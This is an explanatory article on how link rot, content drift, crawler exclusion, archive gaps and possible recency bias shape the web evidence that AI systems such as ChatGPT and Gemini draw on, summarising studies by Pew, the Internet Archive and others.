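# Link rot, recency bias and the web evidence behind AI answers

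## How does a web page come to support an AI answer?

AI systems such as ChatGPT and Google's Gemini answer questions using text from the web. Some of that text went into the language model during training, months or years before the question. The rest comes from pages the system looks up when someone asks. Together they form the system's evidence base, meaning all the text it can draw on for an answer.

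Site owners often delete web pages, rewrite them or close them to automated visitors, and search systems then select among the pages that remain. Older pages have had more time to be lost in these ways, so the available evidence can lean toward newer material. Recency bias, which means ranking the newer-dated of two equally relevant passages higher when the question gives no reason to, can have the same effect. Because both causes produce answers with newer sources, telling them apart requires some knowledge of how a page gets from a website into an answer.

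### The training route

Much of the text that language models learn from comes from Common Crawl, a nonprofit that repeatedly copies a large part of the public web and gives the copies away. According to *Olmo 3* (2025), the technical report on an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, the developers started with 104 Common Crawl releases, running to the end of 2024, which held 252.6 billion documents. They kept 38.8 billion after removing spam and adult sites, pages that were very short or very long, pages full of symbols or repeated phrases, and everything that was not in English.

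The developers next removed repeated text, a step called deduplication. Exact copies made up 67% of the remaining pool, and near-identical copies made up 23% of what was left after that. The developers ended with 9.7 billion documents, sorted them by topic and estimated quality, and used 3.15 billion in the final training mix. Only about one document in eighty reached that mix. Common Crawl visits the same sites repeatedly, and a large share of the discarded documents were repeat copies, so this does not mean that 79 out of 80 web pages were lost.

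Deduplication also determines which version of a page the model learns from. Among near-identical copies, the Olmo developers kept the one with the latest crawl date. This rule preserves the text of an old page that has never changed, but if the owner changed one figure in a long text, the earlier figure can disappear from the pool. The pipeline in *CORTEX* (2026) instead keeps the earliest occurrence of each text among exact copies within a single crawl. The text is the same whichever exact copy is kept, and only the address and date attached to it may differ. According to *CORTEX*, the text extraction tool Resiliparse, which the Olmo developers used, does not reliably recover a page's publication date.

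A trained model can reproduce many of the facts in these documents, but it cannot reliably say where a fact came from. *Cite Pretrain* (Huang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested GPT-4.1 on questions about scientific papers without letting it search. Its answers scored 93.0 out of 100 for correctness, while its citations scored 0.0 for precision. The test was somewhat hard on GPT-4.1, which could not be restricted to a list of valid titles as smaller models were. Its citation precision was 23.0 on questions drawn from Wikipedia, where an article's title is often just the name of its subject.

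Special training reduces the problem. Huang and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters on documents with titles attached, and its citations on the science questions had a precision of 2.4%. Adding exercises that linked facts to titles in both directions raised precision to 32.6%, but about two thirds of the citations still did not match the expected paper. A page that disappeared years ago may therefore still influence an answer through an old crawl, and the reader has no way to see this.

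### The retrieval route

A retrieval-grounded answer is one that a language model writes from documents fetched for that question. The process usually begins with searches that the user never typed. In an example from Google's guide for website owners, a user asks how to fix a lawn full of weeds, and the model may search for "best herbicides for lawns" and "remove weeds without chemicals". *Understanding ChatGPT Citations* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) recorded the searches behind ChatGPT's answers in four versions of the product. In the three newer versions, none of the observable searches repeated the user's wording exactly. One version, which reasons at greater length, ran about twelve searches per answer.

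The searches go to an index, a searchable store of pages that a crawler collected earlier. A fast search, called first-stage retrieval, picks perhaps a hundred candidate passages from this index by shared words or closeness of meaning. A slower model, the reranker, then reorders the candidates by how relevant it judges them to be. Fang, Tao and colleagues (2025) describe this arrangement in *Do Large Language Models Favor Recent Content?* and note that language models now often do the reranking. Commercial systems may not follow it exactly.

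Finally, the model writes an answer from some of the pages and cites a few. Chen and Koudas (2026), in *What Drives AI Citations?*, observed this step by sending 651 questions about US home internet service to a small ChatGPT model through its programming interface. For each question, the system ran about four searches, consulted 26 pages on average and cited 3. All 22,315 cited addresses came from the system's own searches. The model cited higher-ranked pages far more often, choosing 43.8% of those in first place and 3.5% of those in places 11 to 20. For the newest version on the ChatGPT website, Jiang and colleagues counted about 23 candidate pages per answer and 6 or 7 citations, including supporting pages that ChatGPT attaches to a citation.

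### Where an older page can drop out

The simplest loss is link rot, the failure of a web address to return any page. Content drift is harder to notice because the address still works but no longer shows what an author cited. *Scholarly Context Adrift* (Jones, Van de Sompel and colleagues, 2016) gives the example of the IceCube Neutrino Observatory's homepage, which changed dramatically between May and August 2009, around the time that a scientific article cited it. The paper also reports that a University of Hawaii page cited in 1997 was identical 19 years later. Whatever the average rate of loss, age alone is a poor guide to whether a particular page has disappeared or changed.

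A web archive may hold a snapshot, a dated copy of a page. *HTTP Framework for Time-Based Access to Resource States* (Van de Sompel, 2013) defines it as a resource that "encapsulates a prior state of the Original Resource". The snapshot has its own address in the archive, so a crawler that returns to the page's original address will not find it there.

A page can also be online and unchanged but closed to crawlers. Site owners usually do this with robots.txt, a file that sets out which pages crawlers may fetch. Koster, Illyes and colleagues specify in *Robots Exclusion Protocol* that crawlers "are requested to honor" these rules, which "are not a form of access authorization". The file therefore works only if whoever runs the crawler cooperates. Owners can write separate rules for each named crawler, so they can allow a search engine's crawler and disallow one from a company that collects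 training text.

Next, a search engine may never have indexed the page, or may have indexed it but still keep it out of AI answers. Google makes a page eligible for its AI features only if the page is indexed and can appear in search with a text snippet, and the site participates in those features. Google announced a test of a switch that lets site owners withdraw from AI answers while keeping their pages in ordinary search, in *New opportunities, control and insights for website owners*.

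An eligible page may still rank too low for the model to read it, or the model may read it and cite something else. Tian, Chen and colleagues (2026) found in *Diagnosing and Repairing Citation Failures in Generative Engine Optimization* that 43% of topically relevant pages received no citation in their experiments. To find out why, they compared 949 pairs of pages, each containing one cited and one uncited page retrieved for the same question. In 65.5% of the pairs, the uncited page did not match what the question asked for. This category includes outdated information, missing details and pages about the wrong country, and the study does not report a separate figure for outdated pages. In another 23.6%, the system could not properly fetch the uncited page or extract its text. A language model made these diagnoses, and human annotators agreed with it on 84% of a sample of 100.

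These losses affect the two routes differently. A page that went offline in 2020 can remain in training data through a 2018 crawl, but a search index that follows the live web will eventually drop it. A page that blocks training crawlers can still be available for retrieval.

### How the losses add up

The table below follows 1,000 older pages and 1,000 newer ones along the retrieval route. All its numbers are invented. Every page starts out relevant to a question users ask, and each percentage applies only to the pages that passed the previous step. Newer pages pass each step at a rate of 95%.

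| Step | Older pages that pass | Older pages left | Newer pages left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Address still works | 85% | 850 | 950 |
| Relevant text is still there | 90% | 765 | 903 |
| Open to the crawler | 85% | 650 | 857 |
| In the index | 90% | 585 | 815 |
| Ranked high enough to be read | 80% | 468 | 774 |
| Cited | 80% | 375 | 735 |

No single step removes more than a fifth of the older pages, yet 625 of the 1,000 are gone by the end, and the newer pages receive about twice as many citations. Real systems remove a much larger share of pages in the last two steps, as the 3 citations from 26 consulted pages show. A step changes the ratio of old to new pages only if it removes them at different rates. The ratio among the citations equals the starting ratio multiplied, at each step, by the older pages' pass rate divided by the newer pages' pass rate. In the example, the ratio has already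 fallen to 585 to 815 before any ranking.

The calculation is valid only because each percentage refers to the pages that passed the previous step. Multiplying rates from six separate studies, each with its own sample, could give a badly wrong result because the steps are not independent. For example, if two steps each remove 20% of pages, 64% pass both when the losses are unrelated, but 80% do when both steps remove the same pages.

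Link rot and crawler exclusion are likely to overlap somewhat. When a neglected server starts returning errors, its pages become unreachable, and under the rules in Koster and colleagues, a crawler that cannot load robots.txt because of a server error must treat the whole site as closed. A well-kept site may instead keep its pages online but change them often and bar AI crawlers.

A low rank can also make a page less likely to be cited, even after it has reached the model. In a controlled experiment, Chen and Koudas gave models the same eight sources in different orders. ChatGPT's model cited a source in 60% of answers when it came first and in 43% when it came last, while Gemini's model showed no such effect.

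The two routes are not fully separate. Chen and Koudas asked ChatGPT's model, without search, which brands and websites it would recommend for each question. When the model had named a brand, it included that brand in its searches in 67% of cases, compared with 11% for brands it had not named. The odds of being cited were 1.60 times as high for websites it had named as for other websites at the same rank. A site missing from the training data may therefore also do worse in retrieval. These are associations, and well-known brands also differ from obscure ones in size, press coverage and incoming links.

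### Young citations and recency bias

Suppose an index holds 100 equally good pages on how to descale a kettle, 80 from the past two years and 20 older. A system that ignores dates and cites ten of these pages at random will cite eight recent ones on average. Someone who looked only at the dates of the citations would see a strong lean toward recent pages, even though the system has no preference for them.

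Relevance can have the same effect. A time-sensitive query is one whose correct answer changes over time, so a newer source is more likely to be right. For a question about the current passport fee, a page from this year is better evidence than one from 2015, and a system should put it first.

A test of recency bias must hold both supply and relevance fixed. Fang and colleagues took pairs of passages that human assessors had given the same relevance grade and asked language models to choose the more relevant one. They then added invented dates, 1980 to the chosen passage and 2025 to the other, and asked again. Only the dates changed, so any systematic change of choice must come from them, and the models reversed some of their choices.

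Evidence from working products is less direct. Jiang and colleagues tested whether ChatGPT was more likely to cite the newer pages among those it had already retrieved. Their measure is roughly the probability that a cited page is newer than an uncited one, so 0.5 means no preference for newer or older pages. It was 0.482 in one version and 0.535 in another, and neither differed reliably from 0.5. Chen and Koudas compared pages from the same website and found 5.1% fewer citations for each standard deviation of page age, but the effect did not pass all of their checks.

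An effect that is weak at the citation step could still be stronger earlier, when search and ranking select the candidates. Chen and Koudas also found that ChatGPT added the current year to 23% of its searches, which may favor pages that mention that year before any candidates are compared. This is often sensible for questions about internet prices and offers, but would be much harder to justify for a question about how a fiber connection works.

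## How fast do web pages disappear or change?

A web server answers each request with a numeric status code. The code 200 means it is sending a page, and 404 means it found nothing at that address. Most studies of link rot collect addresses that once worked, request them again years later and count the codes. Their estimates of the share lost range from about a quarter to about two thirds, largely because they use different samples and define a dead link differently.

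The best-known estimate comes from the Pew Research Center's *When Online Content Disappears* (Chapekis, Bestvater and colleagues, 2024). The researchers took just under 1 million pages that Common Crawl had collected between 2013 and 2023, about 91,000 for each year, and requested them again in October and early November 2023. A quarter were gone. The share was 38% for pages collected in 2013, about 20% for those from 2021 and 8% for those from 2023. Pages missing from sites that still worked made up 16% of the sample, and pages whose whole site was gone made up another 9%.

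Link rot alone therefore shifts the supply of pages toward newer ones. Of every 100 pages from the 2013 crawl, 62 were left, compared with 92 from the 2023 crawl. If both crawls had started with the same number of relevant pages on a subject, only about two thirds as many older pages as newer ones would have been left for a search engine to rank.

"From 2013" means that Common Crawl copied the page in that year, though the owner may have published it much earlier. The sample excludes pages that appeared and vanished between two crawls, so the loss among all pages ever published is probably higher.

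Chapekis and colleagues also followed the links on three kinds of pages that were online in spring 2023.

| Where the links were | Dead links | Pages with at least one dead link |
|---|---|---|
| Government websites | 6% | 21% |
| News websites (links to other sites) | 5% | 23% |
| Reference sections of English Wikipedia | 11% | 54% |

These samples mix links of all ages, so the percentages are not comparable with the 38% for pages from 2013. The last column also depends on how many links a page has and how many the researchers tested. A typical government page had 50 links, and they tested a random tenth of them. They would usually have missed the dead link on a page with only one, so the real share of affected government pages is probably above 21%.

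### Other samples, other answers

Garg, Alam and colleagues at Old Dominion University and the Internet Archive sampled 27.3 million web addresses from the Wayback Machine, the Internet Archive's public collection of page snapshots. The Wayback Machine had first captured these addresses between 1996 and 2021. In 2023, only 35.3% still led to a working page (*Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral*, 2024).

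The greater age of this sample explains only part of the gap with Pew. About 60% of addresses first captured between 2012 and 2021 were dead, compared with 38% in Pew's worst year. The sampling probably accounts for some of the rest. In *Longitudinal Sampling of URLs From the Wayback Machine*, Garg, Alam and colleagues (2025) aimed for 1 million addresses per year of first capture and reduced the share from very large domains such as Yahoo and Twitter. This gave small sites more weight, and about a third of the domains in the sample no longer existed.

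The team also added home pages to fill out the early years, which had too few addresses. This is a likely reason why nearly half of the addresses from 1996 to 2000 still worked, a higher share than for addresses first captured after 2011.

The highest widely circulated figure, 66.5%, measures how many links were lost, not how many of the pages they pointed to disappeared. *At Least 66.5% of Links to Sites in the Last 9 Years* (Stox) used data from Ahrefs, a company that sells search-marketing tools, on links pointing to about 2 million websites since January 2013. It counted a link as lost when the page that had contained it no longer did, even if the page it pointed to still worked.

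Of the links, 74.5% were lost. In 34.2% of those cases, the owner had removed the link from a page that still existed. In only 4.11%, Ahrefs recorded the linking page as "not found". In the largest group, 47.7%, Ahrefs had dropped the linking page from its own index for various reasons, including that it could no longer crawl the page. Together, these last two groups mean that at most 39% of all links were lost because the page carrying them had disappeared.

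Stox's headline figure of 66.5% also contains a calculation error. He subtracts 6.45 points for temporary errors and 1.55 for technical exclusions from 74.5%, but those two percentages are shares of the lost links, while 74.5% is a share of all links. A consistent calculation gives about 68.5%, so "at least 66.5%" still holds for the share of links lost, though it is a poor estimate of how many web pages have disappeared.

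Links in news articles are a closer match to the sources used in AI answers, because journalists usually link to a page as evidence. *The Paper of Record Meets an Ephemeral Web* (Zittrain, Bowers and Stanton, 2021) examined links to outside sites in 553,693 *New York Times* articles from 1996 to mid-2019. It focused on the 72% that were deep links, which lead to a specific page instead of a home page. A quarter of these were dead, and the share was higher for older links, at 6% for 2018, 43% for 2008 and 72% for 1998.

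In such data, differences caused by the age of links can easily seem to have another cause. About 36% of links in the Sports section were dead, compared with only 13% in The Upshot, the newspaper's data-journalism section, but the average Sports link was almost nine years old and the average Upshot link four. Zittrain and colleagues therefore compared the number of dead links in each section with the number expected from the years in which the links were published. Some differences remained. Deep links to government and university sites failed more often than others, even before the removal of US government pages in 2025. Zittrain and colleagues suggest that these institutions keep their domain names for decades while each new administration or web team reorganizes the pages on them.

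The Internet Archive's *Gone but Not Forgotten* (2026) found that 40% of about 88,000 outside links collected from archived *New York Times* pages published in 2013 were dead. That is close to Pew's 38% for pages from the same year, though the *Times* links had a little longer to fail. Many of these dead pages survive as snapshots.

### Where the studies draw the line

The studies treat several common outcomes differently. A server may take too long to respond, or refuse access with the code 403, which leaves the visitor unable to tell whether the page still exists. It may redirect a request for an old article to the site's home page, or show an error message while reporting the success code 200, which researchers call a soft 404.

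| What happens on request | Chapekis and colleagues | Garg and colleagues | Zittrain and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Page not found (404) | Dead | Dead | Dead |
| Access refused (403) | Working | Dead | Dead |
| Server does not answer in time | Working | Dead | Dead |
| Deep link leads to the home page | Working | Working | Dead |
| Error page with code 200 | Working | Working | Working |

Chapekis and colleagues deliberately chose the most cautious definition of a missing page. They counted a page as gone only if its domain had no entry in the internet's address directory or the server returned one of nine error codes. They also rechecked many failures in later rounds, which matters because some pages are only temporarily unavailable. For *The Availability and Persistence of Web References in D-Lib Magazine*, McCown, Chan and colleagues tested the same 4,387 addresses three times a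 week for 25 weeks, and many of them failed on one visit and worked on another.

The measured rate of link loss depends heavily on which pages count as dead, as a recent sample of sources behind AI answers shows. Zhang (2026), in *When 200 OK Is Not an Answer*, requested 4,795 addresses from ExpertQA, a collection of machine-written answers whose claims and sources experts had checked in 2023. By October 2026, 11.8% of the addresses were dead by status code, and another 25.7% refused the request. The loss is therefore about 12% if refusals count as working pages and about 37% if they all count as dead.

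Many of the refused pages still exist. Across Zhang's whole sample, which also included popular and less popular websites, a full browser received code 200 for 43.5% of the pages that had refused a simpler program. Pew's rule is therefore the better guide to what owners have deleted. But an AI system that is refused still cannot read the page, so the stricter count better reflects the evidence available to it. Zhang made all requests from one location, and requests from elsewhere might be refused more or less often.

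### Half-lives and survival curves

A survival curve shows what share of a group of pages still works after one year, two years and so on. The half-life is the time the curve takes to fall to 50%.

The simplest way to estimate how fast web pages disappear is to check links of different ages on the same day. McCown and colleagues did this with links from a magazine about digital libraries. At their last check, in February 2005, 6% of the addresses cited in 2004 and 52% of those cited in 1995 had failed, so they estimated a half-life of about ten years. They compared this with earlier estimates of about two years for 361 randomly chosen web addresses, and about four and six years for links in computer science articles.

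If half of a set of pages disappears in ten years, the share left after twenty depends on the pattern of loss. If the same fraction of the remaining pages disappeared each year, a quarter would be left. In the magazine's data, the share of the original pages lost instead grew by about five percentage points a year, and at that pace none would be left after twenty years.

In Pew's sample, about 20% of pages had disappeared after two and a half years and 38% after ten, which fits neither pattern. If pages from different years behave alike, more than 8% of the remaining pages disappeared each year at first, and only about 3% a year after that. On that assumption, a page that has already survived several years is more likely than a new one to last another year. Fewer than half of the 2013 pages had disappeared after ten years, so their half-life is longer than that.

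Among web pages that were already dead in 2023, Garg and colleagues at Old Dominion University found a median lifespan of 2.3 years, with 8.8 years for home pages and 1.3 years for deeper pages. Leaving out pages that were still live lowers these medians.

A made-up example of ten pages shows why. Four stop working, after one, two, three and six years. Five still work when checked after ten years. The tenth also works, but it went online only four years before the check, so nobody knows yet how long it will last. The median lifespan of the four dead pages is 2.5 years.

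The standard way to use all ten pages is the Kaplan–Meier estimate. Each time a page disappears, the estimate multiplies the surviving share so far by the fraction of pages still under observation that survived that point. The page with only four years of history counts until year four and then drops out.

| Years online | Pages under observation | Pages lost | Surviving share, all ten pages | Surviving share, dead pages only |
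|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 1 | 90% | 75% |
| 2 | 9 | 1 | 80% | 50% |
| 3 | 8 | 1 | 70% | 25% |
| 6 | 6 | 1 | 58% | 0% |

At year six, five of the six remaining pages survive, so the estimated survival rate falls to 58% (70% × 5/6). The curve never reaches 50% when all ten pages are included, so the half-life is more than ten years, but leaving out the working pages reduces it to two. Garg and colleagues used the Kaplan–Meier method to obtain half-lives of nine years for home pages and one year for deeper pages. However, they applied it only to the 7.4 million dead addresses, and the method cannot correct for the missing working pages.

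They also found that about 60% of deeper pages first captured between 2012 and 2021 were dead in 2023. The dead pages had a median lifespan of one year, so roughly 30% of the whole group disappeared within a year of first capture.

Two other choices push the estimate up. The team left out 6.4 million addresses with only one snapshot and 2.3 million that had never returned a page to the archive's crawler, and many of these may have been very short-lived. They also used the first failed visit after the last successful one as the date each page disappeared, though the page may have disappeared years earlier. But working pages make up more than a third of the original sample, so leaving them out probably has the larger effect.

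Leaving out pages that are still online also makes newer pages look more fragile than they are. The project's poster, *Some URLs Are Immortal, Most Are Ephemeral* (2024), gives half-lives of 15 to 20 years for addresses from the 1990s, 6 to 7 years for the early 2000s, and six months to three years for 2003 to 2021. A page first captured in 2019 and dead by 2023 cannot have lasted much more than four years, and the calculation excluded pages from 2019 that were still online. Newer pages may disappear sooner, but these figures cannot establish that.

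In a Pew study of Twitter, Chapekis and colleagues followed nearly 5 million posts from spring 2023. Only 18% had disappeared by the end of the study, about two to three months after people had posted them. Half of those disappeared within six days, but that figure doesn't show how long tweets usually last because it leaves out the posts that were still up.

### Pages that change behind the same address

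To measure content drift, Zittrain and colleagues randomly sampled 4,500 links that still worked from *Times* articles published in the previous 11 years. Reviewers compared each linked page with the article and judged whether the information the journalist had pointed to was still there. It was missing from 13% of the pages. The share was 4% for links from 2019 and about 25% for links from 2009.

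Nearly all of these cases were ordinary updates. For example, a 2008 article about a congressional race in Staten Island linked to a New York City Council member's web page, but the address later led to the page of whoever held the seat. The council had good reason to keep the page current, but a reader looking for the 2008 candidate would find someone else.

Drift adds considerably to the losses from link rot. Of the *Times* links from 2008, 43% were dead. If a quarter of the rest had drifted, as with links from 2009, then about 57% of links roughly ten years old no longer led to what the journalist saw. Search indexes have the same problem, because a crawler that returns to an address usually replaces the old text with the new. The page still counts as available and can still appear in an AI answer, even though the earlier evidence is gone.

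Resold domains are rarer but can do more damage. When a domain name expires, a new owner can put unrelated material at the old addresses. Zittrain and colleagues found this in about 1% of the drifted links. Their best-known example, which did not come from the newspaper, is a domain that Supreme Court Justice Samuel Alito had cited in an opinion. Its buyer posted a sarcastic comment there about how quickly linked information disappears.

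Redirects are harder to classify. When Garg and colleagues requested the addresses in their sample in June 2023, 40% redirected the crawler. Often this was harmless, such as a move from an unencrypted to an encrypted version of the same page. But about 3.5 million led to an address that was more than a technical variant of the original. Some old pages led to their site's home page, others to a login form or an online pharmacy, and 489 addresses from 82 domains led to the same YouTube video, a pop song that people use as a prank.

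A redirect can also hide a failure that affects only software. *Examining persistence of European open repository infrastructure and its diffusion* (2026), a study of online collections of research papers, lists 148 collections whose main address redirected visitors while the separate address for automated access to their records had failed. A person might still find the papers in these collections, but software that depends on the second address would get no records.

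### Measuring drift by comparing snapshots

Human reviewers can judge a few thousand pages, but research on scholarly articles covers over a million references, so it relies on archives and text comparison. In *Scholarly Context Not Found* (2014), Klein, Van de Sompel and colleagues extracted the web addresses from science, technology and medicine articles published between 1997 and 2012. They excluded links to other journal articles, which publishers and special archives work to preserve, and kept links to project sites, software, blogs and similar pages.

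Even fairly recent references had failed. infoDOCKET's *The Trouble with Reference Rot* (2015) reports that in articles from 2012, 13% of such links were dead in papers from arXiv, a preprint repository, and 22% in journals from the publisher Elsevier. Klein and colleagues estimated that link rot or content drift affected one in five articles, and seven in ten of those that cited the web. They checked whether each address still worked and whether an archive held a snapshot from around the publication date, but they did not compare any texts. Their method tests whether a reader could recover the original page, but doesn't show how many pages had changed.

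Jones and colleagues used the same 1,059,742 references to measure the change directly. For each reference, they searched 19 web archives for the last snapshot before the citing article appeared and the first one after it. If the two snapshots had identical text, they assumed the article's author had seen that text. They then downloaded the live page and compared it with the snapshot closest to the publication date.

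The comparison used four scores from 0 to 100. Two measure which characters the texts share, one compares the important words, and one, Simhash, compares short overlapping pieces of text and so is affected by their order. Jones and colleagues averaged the four scores and counted any average below 100 as drift. By this standard, 76% of the 241,091 references they could compare had changed by August 2015.

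That threshold is very strict, since a new date in the page footer is enough to cross it. For references from 2012, only about 25% of pages were completely unchanged three years later, but 60% to 70% scored above a more lenient limit of 80. For references from 2009, the share above 80 was about 60% in the arXiv papers and about 40% in the other two collections.

No threshold on such a scale separates trivial edits from important ones. In an example from Jones and colleagues, "birds eat cats" and "cats eat birds" have an average score of 91.8, well above the lenient limit, although the meaning is reversed. Replacing "cats" with "cake" gives 77.5, which is below the limit. On a long page, a corrected dosage or a new price would barely change the score.

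The sample is biased in both directions. The comparison excluded pages that changed between the two snapshots. These fast-changing pages made up almost a third of all references, so the measured drift is probably too low. On the other hand, about a third of the original references pointed to home pages, where much of the drift doesn't matter to the reader. The most frequent was the home page of R, a programming language for statistics, and an author who cites it usually means the software, not the news items shown that week.

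### Error pages that report success

Drift measurements can also go wrong when a site returns text that is not a version of the page. Zhang tested for soft 404s by requesting addresses made of 16 random characters, which almost certainly never existed. Of the sites that answered, 13.1% returned the success code 200, some with an error message and some with their home page. In 28 of the 172 cases, the language model Zhang used labelled the response as a normal page with content. The text alone did not reveal the problem, which was that it did not belong to the requested address.

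Simple checks catch most failures of this kind. Zhang flagged a response if it contained fewer than 930 characters of text, if it resembled the site's response to a made-up address, or if a link to a specific page had led to the home page. Together these rules found 86% of the unusable responses in a reviewed sample and wrongly flagged about 6% of the usable ones. The unusable responses also included tests that ask visitors to prove they are human, and pages whose main text appears only after a browser runs the site's code.

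Counting error pages, substitute pages and parked domains raised the share of lost addresses among ExpertQA's sources from 11.8% to 16.0%. The link-rot studies that relied on status codes probably missed some such losses, though the size of the gap may differ in other samples.

The effect on drift was much larger. Zhang took claims that a cited passage had supported in 2023 and used a language model to check whether the live page still supported them. When Zhang counted every response with the code 200 as the real page, 21.9% of the claims appeared to have lost their support. After Zhang removed the unusable responses, the figure was 5.8%. Of the 274 apparent cases of drift, 96 were error pages, substitute pages or parked domains, 73 were refusals or checks that the visitor was human, and 48 were incomplete pages. Only 57 were real pages that, by the model's assessment, no longer supported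 the claim.

This figure covers about three years and concerns specific claims, whereas Jones and colleagues counted any change in the text. A page can gain new menus, dates and announcements every month and still contain the cited sentence.

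## How much of the lost web do archives hold?

A page that has disappeared from its original address may survive as a snapshot. To find out how often this happens, Sawood Alam of the Internet Archive looked up the 5.4 million addresses from Pew's study in the Wayback Machine. They came from both the general sample and the government, news and Wikipedia links.

Alam sorted the pages into four groups: preserved (live and archived), rescued (dead but archived), endangered (live but not archived) and vanished (dead and not archived).

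| | In the Wayback Machine | Not in the Wayback Machine | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alive | 56% (preserved) | 18% (endangered) | 74% |
| Dead | 16% (rescued) | 10% (vanished) | 26% |
| Total | 72% | 28% | 100% |

The Wayback Machine held copies of 76% of the live pages (56 of 74) and 62% of the dead ones (16 of 26). If the 18 live pages without a copy went offline before anyone saved them, the share of all pages that are both offline and unarchived would rise from 10% to 28%.

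Coverage was weaker in the general sample, which is closer to a cross-section of the web. In that sample, 27% of pages were dead, and only about half of those had a snapshot (13% of all pages). Among pages from 2013, 38% were dead, and the Wayback Machine held about 38% of those, or roughly 15% of all pages from that year. The summary at the top of Alam's post mistakenly gives the 15% as a share of the dead pages.

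Of every 100 pages from 2013, 62 were still online, about 15 survived only in the archive and about 23 had vanished. Archived snapshots increase the number of these pages available by about a quarter, but only for readers or AI systems that can find them.

### Why coverage looks better than it is

The Wayback Machine appears to have copies of almost all the dead pages from the last three years of Pew's sample. Alam attributes this to the fact that Pew drew its sample from Common Crawl, and the Internet Archive has added recent Common Crawl data to the Wayback Machine. A page that Common Crawl never visited would have been much less likely to be there.

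By a rough calculation, leaving out pages from 2021 to 2023 lowers the share of dead pages that were rescued from 48% to about 40%. With 100 pages from each of the 11 years, 297 would be dead and 143 of those rescued. Pew found that 20% of pages from 2021 and 8% from 2023 were dead. If the figure for 2022 was 14%, those three years account for 42 dead pages, nearly all rescued. Subtracting 42 from both totals leaves 101 rescued out of 255 dead.

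The sample of *New York Times* links has a stronger bias because Alam collected them from *Times* pages that were already in the Wayback Machine, and a crawler that saves a page often also saves the pages it links to. The archive held about 95% of the dead links from 2013, compared with 38% of the dead pages from that year in Pew's sample. About 2% of all the *Times* links had vanished. Links in a major newspaper may also be better archived than most, but the two explanations cannot be separated using this sample.

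Alam used status codes to decide which pages were alive, but a page can return the success code after its original content is gone. In *Diving into Digital Ephemera*, Meehan manually checked 217 websites that the Library of Congress had archived in 2005, around the death of Pope John Paul II. Only about 73% of the addresses that returned the success code in 2022 still had the expected content. Some of the pages Alam classed as preserved may therefore survive only as snapshots, and some of those classed as endangered may already be gone.

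A snapshot may also be useless. *Where Did the Web Archive Go?* (2021) describes a 2012 snapshot of Amazon's home page that contained only a "Service Unavailable" error, although the archive reported success to anyone who requested it. Other snapshots contain only a redirect. *Impact of URI Canonicalization on Memento Count* (2017) reports that eight archives together listed 714,470 snapshots of google.com, but warns against treating such a total as the number of usable copies. Alam checked whether a snapshot existed but did not examine its contents.

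Alam may overstate the losses by counting any page that returns an error code as dead. This definition seems to include pages that merely refused the request, which Pew counted as working. That may help explain why Alam found 26% of all the addresses dead, while Pew found that only 5% to 11% of links on government, news and Wikipedia pages were dead. Alam also counted each address once, whereas Pew could count a widely used link many times.

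### What archives miss

Many modern pages arrive as a nearly empty frame, and a script then loads the text. If the crawler saves the frame but not the data the script requests, the snapshot has little or no content. Garg and colleagues give Twitter as an example.

*PixelConfig* (2026) measured a related loss by looking for Meta's tracking script on live websites and in their latest Wayback Machine snapshots. About 51% of the scripts found on popular sites were missing from the snapshots, as were 40% of those on health sites. A missing script does not mean that the page's text is missing too, but it shows that a snapshot can omit parts of a page even when the site has not barred the archive's crawler.

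A crawler without an account gets a login form or the first lines of an article behind a paywall. It usually cannot reach records that appear only after someone fills in a search form. Some sites block automated visitors or limit how many pages they can request. Others show different content in different countries, so the archive may save a version that few of the site's usual readers saw. *Lost, But Preserved* (Alam and Graham, 2025) lists all these obstacles, along with the Internet Archive's limited resources and the difficulty of finding new pages in time.

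Late discovery matters because many pages disappear early. A crawler finds pages mostly by following links, so it may take months to reach a page deep inside a small site. If the owner removes the page before then, the archive will have no record of it.

*Estimating Absolute Web Crawl Coverage From Longitudinal Set Intersections* (2026) uses repeated crawls of German university and research websites to estimate how much a crawl missed. If each crawl captures a random share *p* of the available pages, and a share *r* of pages survives each year, then the share of one crawl's pages that also appears in a crawl *t* years later is *p* × *r*^*t*. Extrapolating the observed overlap back to a gap of zero years gives *p*.

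The estimates were 46% for *p* and 73% for *r*, so a second crawl a year later would contain about 34% of the first one's pages. Each crawl missed more than half of the pages it could have reached, though several crawls together would cover more. The true coverage of a single crawl may be lower than 46%, because real crawls are not random and tend to return to the same well-linked pages. This increases the overlap and inflates the estimate of *p*.

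### Which sites, countries and languages archives cover

*How Much of the Web Is Archived?* (Ainsworth, AlSum and colleagues, 2012) found that the share of addresses with at least one snapshot ranged from 35% to 90%, depending on whether the addresses had been listed by a web directory, a bookmarking site, a link-shortening service or search engines. The numbers are old, but they show why no single percentage describes archive coverage. In every sample, archives had captured fewer than a third of the addresses more than once a month, so they may have missed the cited version of a page that changes often.

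A small number of popular domains accounted for nearly half of the Wayback Machine index that Garg and colleagues sampled.

National archives fill some of the gaps. *Profiling Web Archive Coverage for Top-Level Domain and Content Language* (2013) found that the Internet Archive held most of what the other archives held, but the Catalan and Icelandic archives matched or beat it on .cat and .is addresses. Alam searched only the Wayback Machine, so some pages in the vanished group may survive elsewhere, especially those from countries with strong archives of their own.

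Common Crawl's news collection, CC-News, also favors some publishers. Its crawler finds articles through news feeds and sitemaps, so it tends to miss outlets that do not maintain them. *Infini-News* (Lazzaroni, Lasser and Solovev, 2026) extracted 1.36 billion articles from the collection, covering August 2016 to April 2026. About 22% came from the United States and 37% were in English. Only 26,000 to 42,000, depending on the language-detection program, were in Yoruba, which tens of millions of people speak. The crawler's gaps are only part of the cause, because publishers also put far less news online in Yoruba. Either way, an AI system that depends on the collection has little Yoruba news to draw on.

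### How often the Wayback Machine captured news pages

The Wayback Machine's coverage of news home pages fell sharply in 2025. Deck and Tameez (2025), in *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*, counted snapshots of 100 major news sites. Gizmodo's *The Wayback Machine's Snapshotting Operations Are Undergoing a 'Breakdown'* gives their totals as 1.2 million between January 1 and May 15, and 148,628 between May 17 and October 1. That is a fall from about 89 snapshots per site per day to about 11. The *Kyiv Post* went from 85 a day to one and had none on 52 days, according to Briefly's *The Wayback Machine's snapshots of news homepages plummet*.

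Mark Graham, the director of the Wayback Machine, said that some archiving projects had broken down in May and that the problem was fixed. He also said that the Internet Archive had saved some material that was not yet visible because its index was unfinished. If so, later indexing should have raised the count. But The A.V. Club's *The Internet Archive has been archiving way less lately* reports that when Nieman Lab repeated its analysis on October 19, the total for the same period had fallen slightly.

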